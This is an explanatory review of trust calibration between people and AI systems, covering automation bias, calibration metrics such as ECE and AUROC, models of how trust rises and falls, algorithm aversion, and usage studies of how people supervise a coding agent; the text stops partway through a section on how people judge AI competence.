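# Trust calibration in human-AI teams and misplaced confidence in AI that seems competent

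## What it means for trust in an AI to be calibrated

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an AI system matches the system's performance. It matters wherever a person has the final say over the system's output, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's interpretation, a programmer reviews code written by a model, or a student gets an answer from a chatbot. Each has to decide whether to accept, adapt or reject the output. Someone who trusts the system more than its performance warrants will let errors through, and someone who trusts it less will reject useful help.

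Before today's AI, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, developed the idea of calibrated trust for autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that opens with failures caused by too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

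### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the same definition. When the agent is an AI system, the person is vulnerable because they could lose something by relying on it. Trust is unnecessary when there is no uncertainty, such as when a person has already worked out a calculator's answer by hand.

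Reliance is whether the person then accepts, adapts or rejects the output. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to serve the person's goal. Trust usually affects reliance, but other factors can intervene. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

People can also rely on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students considered their teaching assistants and instructors more reliable sources of knowledge than an AI. But they often avoided asking them for fear of being judged, and took their questions to the AI, which was available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. Anyone who looked only at how often these students used each source would wrongly conclude that they trusted the AI more. Usage counts are an even poorer guide to whether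 the AI deserves trust, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also warns against confusing use with trustworthiness.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard names for the two failures come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. (They add a term for managers and designers: "abuse" is automating a function without due regard for what that does to the people who work with it.)

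These words describe how a person generally uses a system. For single answers, researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts a wrong output from the AI, and under-reliance when a person rejects a correct one. The same person can do both within an hour.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other available evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence.

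People can rely too much on an automated aid even after being told that it can fail. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, and the experimenters told them that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

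Yet the students estimated that the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. If those estimates are a fair measure of trust, the students trusted the aid too little and still relied on it too much. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. On average, students with the aid still responded correctly to more events than students without it (88.7 versus 83.7).

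### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See treat calibration as one of several properties that make trust appropriate. They define it as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. When trust exceeds those capabilities, they call it overtrust, which can lead to misuse. When trust falls short, they call it distrust, which can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a system's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% on a new kind of problem, but a user's trust falls only from 85% to 80%. The user's trust has poor resolution, even though its average level is about right.

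Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity). In live tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues ran for *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert trivia players showed functional specificity in how they trusted their AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. On others, the humans saw the AI's suggestion before deciding. A team could mute an AI's buzzer but still read its suggestions, which makes sense if the AI can answer many questions correctly but often buzzes when it shouldn't.

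At the level of individual answers, resolution and specificity become what researchers call discrimination, which is people's ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how much they trust the AI on average.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on its performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Chatbot users seldom know much about process, so they probably base their trust mostly on performance, or on their impression of it.

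### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People discussing trust in AI often conflate how often the AI is right, how sure it sounds, how much the user trusts it and how sure users are of themselves. For example, an AI might answer 80% of a set of questions correctly, in a tone that suggests 95% certainty. Its user might believe that it is right 90% of the time and that she would get 85% right alone, when she would actually get 70%.

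An AI may express confidence through a stated number, its wording or its manner. Here the AI's tone conveys 95% confidence, but its accuracy is 80%, which is a failure of model calibration, a property of the AI. The user's trust is also too high, at 90%, and the 10-point gap between her trust and the AI's accuracy is a failure of trust calibration, a property of the user. Her self-confidence, or belief in her own ability or answer, is 85%, and it is off by more than 10 points.

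Whether a person follows an AI's answers depends largely on how her trust in the AI compares with her self-confidence. Suppose she believes that the AI is right 90% of the time and that she is right 85% of the time. She follows the AI and scores 80%, which is its actual accuracy. If someone then corrects only her trust, so that she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, she starts answering by herself. Her trust is now perfectly calibrated, but her score falls to 70% because she is still overconfident in her own answers.

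She may not notice the drop, either. The perception gap is any difference between how much users believe an AI helped them and how much it measurably did.

### Measuring the calibration of a model

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Language models express confidence in at least three ways: in the probabilities they assign to each piece of text, in stated figures such as "80% sure", and in behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly calibrated in another. Users normally see only the stated figures and the behaviour.

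The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, for which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) is a common reference. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

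Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m.

For example, an AI gives 100 answers, which are grouped into two bins by confidence. It gives 50 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 right (90%), a gap of 0.05. It gives the other 50 with 85% confidence and gets 35 right (70%), a gap of 0.15. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. The AI is overconfident in both bins, by an average of ten percentage points.

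A low ECE doesn't guarantee that an AI's confidence helps users decide which answers to doubt. An AI that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but it gives its correct and incorrect answers the same confidence. Evaluators therefore often add a measure of discrimination, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often someone would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

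The AI in the two-bin example has an AUROC of about 0.66, counting ties as half a win. If it lowered every stated figure by ten points, its ECE would halve to 0.05 and its AUROC would stay the same. An AI can therefore do well on either measure and badly on the other. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an AI can have zero ECE even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found real models whose confidence separated the two well even though their ECE was high.

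Users rarely see either number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, though all of the reports give results on dozens of benchmarks.

### Why the right average level of trust is not enough

A person's trust can have the same defect as the AI that attaches "80%" to everything. If the AI alone would be right on 80 of 100 cases and the person alone on 70, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 56 (0.8 × 0.7), only the AI on 24, only the person on 14, and neither on 6. The table shows how many cases the pair gets right under four ways of using the AI. In the middle two, the first percentage is how often the person follows the AI when only the AI is right, and the second is how often they follow it when only the person is right.

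| Who is right alone | Cases | Always follow | Follow 90% / 80% | Follow 90% / 40% | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 24 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 24 |
| Only the person | 14 | 0 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 14 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 100 | 80 | 80.4 | 86 | 94 |

Someone who knows only the two averages, 80% and 70%, should follow the AI every time, and will score 80. Their trust is perfectly calibrated, but they can't get the remaining 14 cases right without some way to tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

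The person in the 90% / 80% column tries to tell whether the AI is right, but gains only 0.4 of a case over always following it. Cutting the 80% to 40% brings the total to 86. This change also lowers overall reliance on the AI, but that alone does not explain the gain. If the person had followed the AI at this lower rate but picked the cases at random, the total would have been about 77.

Even the ideal level of reliance gives poor results without discrimination. With perfect discrimination, a person follows the AI in 24 of the 38 cases where exactly one of them is right, or 63%. Someone who follows it in a random 63% of those cases will wrongly accept its answer about nine times and wrongly reject it about as often. That person ends up with 76 correct answers in total, fewer than they would get by always following the AI.

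Experimenters measure these two rates directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in most of them participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people who started out wrong switch to correct advice (90% in both middle columns). Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong (20% in the first of those columns and 60% in the second). Final accuracy alone would mix both kinds of case with those in which the person and the AI already agreed.

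The example assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are independent. If the AI were also right on every case the person gets right, both would be right on 70, only the AI on 10, and the best possible total would be 80. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) stress this point about complementarity, in which the team does better than either the human or the AI alone, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. A team can fail to achieve complementarity because people misjudge when to rely on the AI, or because overlapping errors and a wide gap in accuracy left nothing to gain.

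Where there is something to gain, people need a way to tell which of the AI's answers to trust. They might use their own knowledge, a cue in the answer, or what they have learned from outcome feedback (being told after each case what the correct answer was or whether they were right). The AI's stated confidence may not be a reliable guide. In the trivia tournaments, when humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was about as accurate as guessing.

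Evidence from one well-known experiment suggests that discrimination is the larger problem in practice too. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a team's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants answered law school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its recommendations on the wrong questions. The benchmark was an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in the data, so the analysis probably overstates how much a real person could recover, but the conclusion held when Guo and colleagues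 used a more conservative benchmark.

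## How trust rises and falls with experience

Someone who uses an AI system many times can learn how often it is right, and perhaps which of its answers to doubt. How much they learn depends on what they see. An error lowers trust only if the user finds out about it, and someone who stops using a system gets no further evidence.

### Where trust starts

People have some trust in a system before they see it do anything. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed the research on trust in automation and described three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience. New users have little experience with the system, so their trust depends more on the other two layers and on the system's reputation.

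Lee and See add that new users often know what a system is for before they know how well it works, so their early trust may rest on its stated purpose. That trust can be too high. Based on an experiment described below, *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) estimates that people began by assuming that an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time.

High initial trust can also backfire. Lee and See cite evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they discover that it isn't.

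### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Some of the earliest evidence on how trust changes with use comes from experiments by Muir, Lee and Moray, in which volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The volunteers chose whether to leave the plant's controllers on automatic or take over by hand. The experimenters introduced faults and asked the volunteers to rate their trust.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. Operators used automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation,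 the less they monitored it.

Operators' use of automation was related to their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments in which operators rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use a controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when it did not. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, depending on the controller. The ratings alone explain less, because part of that figure comes from the biases, which corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

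A person's use of a system can therefore change while their trust in it stays the same. An operator who makes a serious mistake by hand may switch to automatic control only because she is now less confident in her own skill.

In early work, Muir and Moray reported that trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates but found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Unlike the original operators, the undergraduates also used automatic control more than manual control.

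### Why trust lags behind performance

Lee found that the effects of plant faults on trust were spread over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the largest change immediately after the fault and smaller changes after that.

Suppose a user's trust closes 30% of its gap with the system's actual accuracy in each session. Trust is at 90% when an update cuts the system's accuracy from 90% to 60%. Trust falls to 81% after one session, about 75% after two, and about 70% after three. The user relies too much on the system throughout, even though their trust is moving in the right direction.

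Trust also takes time to recover, and how it recovers depends on the kind of failure. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation works as well as before, from chronic ones, such as a software bug that nobody fixes. After an acute failure, trust falls and then recovers. With a chronic failure, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

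Sometimes trust never fully recovers, even after the automation has. One likely reason is that operators who have switched to manual control can't see that the automatic controller now works. Trust and use affect each other, because people rarely use a system they distrust and so see little that could change their minds. Lee and See argue that two people who differ only slightly in their initial trust can therefore end up far apart, one leaving everything on automatic and the other doing everything by hand.

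The loop can also keep trust too high. People monitor a system less when they trust it, so they may miss its occasional faults and come to trust it even more.

The strength of the loop between trust and use depends on what the system does. An operator has to hand over the pump to see how an automatic controller performs. But a person who keeps asking an AI for advice can learn about it even when they reject the advice, as long as the right answer emerges later.

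### Failures, successes and algorithm aversion

A visible failure usually changes trust more than a success does. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its own judgment. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

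Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that distrust of an algorithm can lead people to choose the worse forecaster. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to future forecasts by a statistical algorithm or by a human. Those who had first seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

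Losing some trust after an error is reasonable, since an error is evidence of unreliability. But the participants wrongly gave the algorithm's errors more weight than the human's, even though the human's were more serious overall.

People may not always judge machines more harshly than other people. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust changed in much the same way in both, and dropped quickly when performance declined.

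Other research has found a preference for algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, told some participants that advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People generally relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, in tasks such as estimating a weight from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how people treat an algorithm whose errors they have not seen, while algorithm aversion is strongest in people who have seen one err. Both results would follow if trust starts high and falls steeply after visible errors, which is the pattern Dzindolet and colleagues observed.

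Self-confidence also affects how much people rely on algorithms. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for algorithms weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Having some control over an algorithm's output may reduce people's aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 paper, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

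An AI's success does not always increase people's trust in it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. The error reduced people's trust in the adviser, but the correction did not increase their trust in the AI. Each participant saw only one such interaction, so a long record of useful corrections might have a different effect.

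### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2021) offer a simple model of these changes in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It treats trust as a running tally of successes and failures. Formally, trust follows a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α for successes and β for failures, and its average is the predicted level of trust:

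$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts can differ from person to person, and the amount added to β is larger for people who react more strongly to failures. The starting values of α and β represent a person's trust before any experience.

Suppose a user starts with α = 3 and β = 2, so that trust, α/(α + β), is 60%. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. If the system fails on first use, β rises to 4 and trust falls to 3/7, or 43%. Three successes in a row are then needed to bring trust back to 60%.

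If the system had instead begun with 40 successes, trust would have reached 43/45, or about 95.6%. One failure would then lower it only to 43/47, or about 91.5%. The same failure lowers trust by about 17 points at the start but only about 4 points later. First impressions matter in this model because few other outcomes have been counted yet.

The example also shows that a user can remain miscalibrated no matter how much experience they gain. If the system is right 80% of the time, then on average every ten uses add 8 to α and 4 to β. Trust settles at 8/12, or 67%, which is 13 points below the system's true accuracy. Trust converges on the true accuracy only if the user gives successes and failures equal weight.

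A tally of this kind also never discounts old evidence, which makes it a poor guide to a system whose developer keeps changing it. After those 40 successes, the system would have to fail 21 times in a row to bring the user's trust below 50%. Most people would surely give up sooner. The exponential pattern from the pasteurisation plant, in which old evidence fades, seems more realistic in that case.

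Both accounts describe a single level of trust in the whole system. To tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, users also have to learn something about individual answers.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn this from the confidence figure an AI attaches to each answer. They recruited 200 people online, and each completed 50 trials. On each trial, the participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether that judgment was right. Each correct judgment earned one cent.

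The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder did not help. The AI was "right" on half of the trials in every condition, so a participant who always accepted its answer would also score 50%. To do better, participants had to learn how the AI's confidence related to its correctness.

The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI confidence. The table shows the AI's typical confidence in each condition when it was right and when it was wrong, followed by how accurately participants judged the AI in their first ten and last ten trials.

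| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. They had learned that a stated confidence of 50% or 60% from this AI suggested its answer was wrong, and they ended up judging it as well as people judged the AI with standard confidence.

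Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other three conditions.

#### Baseline trust and confidence sensitivity

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two quantities that change from trial to trial. Baseline trust, *b*, is how much a person trusts the AI whatever confidence it reports. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is how much weight they give to the reported figure. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the probability that the person gives to its being right, then:

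$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logarithms convert probabilities to log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero, higher probabilities are positive and lower ones are negative. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's figures at face value. A lower *b* means the person is more sceptical of every figure. When *w* is zero, the person ignores the AI's confidence, and when it is negative, they trust an answer less the more confident the AI is.

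After each trial, the person compares what happened with what they expected. Let *g* be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is *g* − *v*, and both quantities move in proportion to it:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \eta_b\,(g - v)$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates, η, determine how much one result changes each quantity. They can differ between *b* and *w*, and between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

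Li and Steyvers estimated that participants started, on average, with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose such a person has an illustrative constant learning rate of 0.18, and the AI gives an answer with 90% confidence. The log-odds of 90% are about 2.20, so the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a probability of about 89%.

The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.89. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44, and confidence sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person will think it is about 76% likely to be right.

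If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been only +0.11, and the person's estimate would have risen from 89% to 90%. One failure lowers the estimate by 13 points and one success raises it by 1, even though the learning rate is the same for both. People who expect a system to succeed learn little from another success. At least part of the greater effect of failures may come from surprise rather than from any special sensitivity to bad news.

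The error also makes the person give less weight to the AI's other confidence figures, whether high or low. An answer with 50% confidence now seems about 61% likely to be right, down from 65%, while one with 10% confidence seems 43% likely to be right, up from 29%.

#### What people learned, and under what conditions

The fitted learning rates suggest that an AI's failures do not always affect trust more than its successes. With the overconfident AI, people changed their baseline trust faster when the AI was wrong (0.46) than when it was right (0.29). With the underconfident AI, they changed their trust faster when the AI was right (0.51 versus 0.14). In each case, they responded most to the result that best revealed the AI's bias.

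By the end, baseline trust had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Confidence sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three conditions where higher confidence meant a better answer.

In the reversed condition, learners finished with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a warning. Non-learners finished with an average of 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a warning. When the AI was wrong, learners updated their sensitivity more than 30 times as fast as non-learners (0.50 versus 0.015).

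These results show that people can learn to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials, or about nine minutes. But the conditions were unusually favourable because participants got immediate feedback on every trial. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may not find out that the answer was wrong until months later, if ever. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder.

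The AI's confidence was also far more informative than a user could normally expect. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from the confidence figure alone. The experiment used one fixed pattern on a single task, so it doesn't show whether the lesson would carry over to other kinds of question.

The task was harder than ordinary use because participants could not check the AI's answers for themselves, as a programmer can by running the code.

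### Repairing trust after errors

After a failure, designers can also try to influence trust directly. Researchers on human-robot interaction have tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises to do better, all borrowed from the way people repair trust with each other. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reviews this work and reports mixed results.

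Repeated failure weakens all of these strategies. Kalluri cites a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. Their later work suggests that apologies work better when people believe the robot can feel emotion, and that explanations work better when people believe it acts on intentions.

Restoring trust is good only if the system deserves it. Users can't learn from an apology how often the system will fail in future, and a promise is informative only if someone has fixed the fault.

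An explanation of why the aid errs can be more useful, because it may help the user predict which cases will go wrong. This fits the finding that operators' trust stopped falling once they understood a chronic fault and could work around it. But an explanation can also make errors seem excusable without helping users spot them. In Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

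De Visser and colleagues' (2020) theory of long-term trust between people and robots takes calibration as the goal. They propose that partners build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows or shrinks with each interaction and affects how the person responds to the next one. The robot should try to repair trust that is too low and dampen trust that is too high, for example by warning the person about the robot's limits. The theory is a framework for research, and the experiments on apologies and promises test only the part about repair.

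Kalluri's own simulation gives an extreme example of why dampening might matter. Trust was highest, at 73 out of 100, when an unreliable robot completed only a third of its tasks. The simulated people followed rules Kalluri wrote, including rules for trust repair, so the result shows only what those rules can produce.

### Trust over months of use

Most of these experiments lasted only one or a few sessions. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. On a scale from 1 to 8, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then stayed about level at 4.9. Ratings of how safely AI systems handle data fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 4.9.

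Between the second and third surveys, the share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 64% to 96%, while their ratings of its reliability barely changed. But the samples were small (21, 36 and 23 people), and Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. Because the samples' membership changed between surveys, the figures also can't be used to trace how any one person's trust developed.

Usage records cover far more people and show what they actually do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on auto-approve to let it proceed without asking. People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed around 750 used it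 in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

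This would be a sensible way for trust to develop, with users trusting the agent more on routine steps and still paying attention to the rest. But the records fit other explanations. People who disliked the agent probably left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

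Interruptions aren't always a sign of vigilance either. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Users may also delegate more because they are more skilled. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction from a user with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. The study measured expertise in the task, which a user can have without having used the agent before. Experts may delegate more because they give clearer instructions, regardless of how much they trust the agent.

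### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In the pasteurisation plant, trust ratings predicted use well. The operators rated their trust in specific controllers and repeatedly chose whether to use those same controllers. General attitudes predict use less well. Lee and See cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated aids in practice.

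Users' approval of an AI agent's actions can be an equally misleading sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But an experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that many people approve without reading.

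Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automated check on most of its plans. Still, the testers had probably got used to clicking "approve", since it seems unlikely that they had come to trust the agent so much more within a single session.

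## How people judge competence from the answers they have seen

People can't test an AI on every question they might ask it, so they form an impression of its ability from the answers they have seen and rely on that impression when they ask something new. An impression that fits those answers can still be badly wrong about how well the AI will answer other questions.

### Generalising from one question to another

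Generalising from one ability to another works fairly well when people judge each other. Someone who can do college physics can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what happens when people reason this way about language models. They use the term "human generalisation function" for what a person believes about a model's chances on one question after seeing how it did on another.

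They illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. After trying both, a user might give A only arithmetic and give B all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, A gets everything right and B gets a third of its problems wrong, even though B can do everything A can and more. (B still gives more correct answers in total, so whether the user is worse off depends on what a wrong answer costs.)

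Vafa and colleagues ran a survey to find out how people generalise from a model's answers. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

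Vafa and colleagues then compared people's beliefs with the performance of eight models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. They scored the match with this formula:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the person's belief that it will. The score is higher when the person is confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. A value of 1 suits a user who would use the model whenever success seems more likely than not, while 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure.

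With α = 1, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 99, it scored worst, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. A likely reason is that a strong model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the next question even when the model will get it wrong.

The difference is small, though. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the figures imply that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those correctly. Vafa and colleagues also estimated these beliefs with a statistical model fitted to the survey, and people formed each belief after seeing a single answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the study doesn't seem to have been repeated with models from 2025 or 2026. The study gives some reason to think that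 a more capable model can be harder to predict where mistakes have serious consequences, but it doesn't measure how well people predict current models.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people misjudge AI's competence because they project human difficulty onto it, assuming that it will struggle with the same questions they do. An AI then looks incompetent when it fails an easy question and brilliant when it solves a hard one.

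Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The AI got 82% right and the people 67%, but the AI's success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Participants who predicted the AI's results still expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. Their forecasts fell with difficulty about half as steeply as other participants' forecasts for a human, so they only partly allowed for the difference between the AI and a person.

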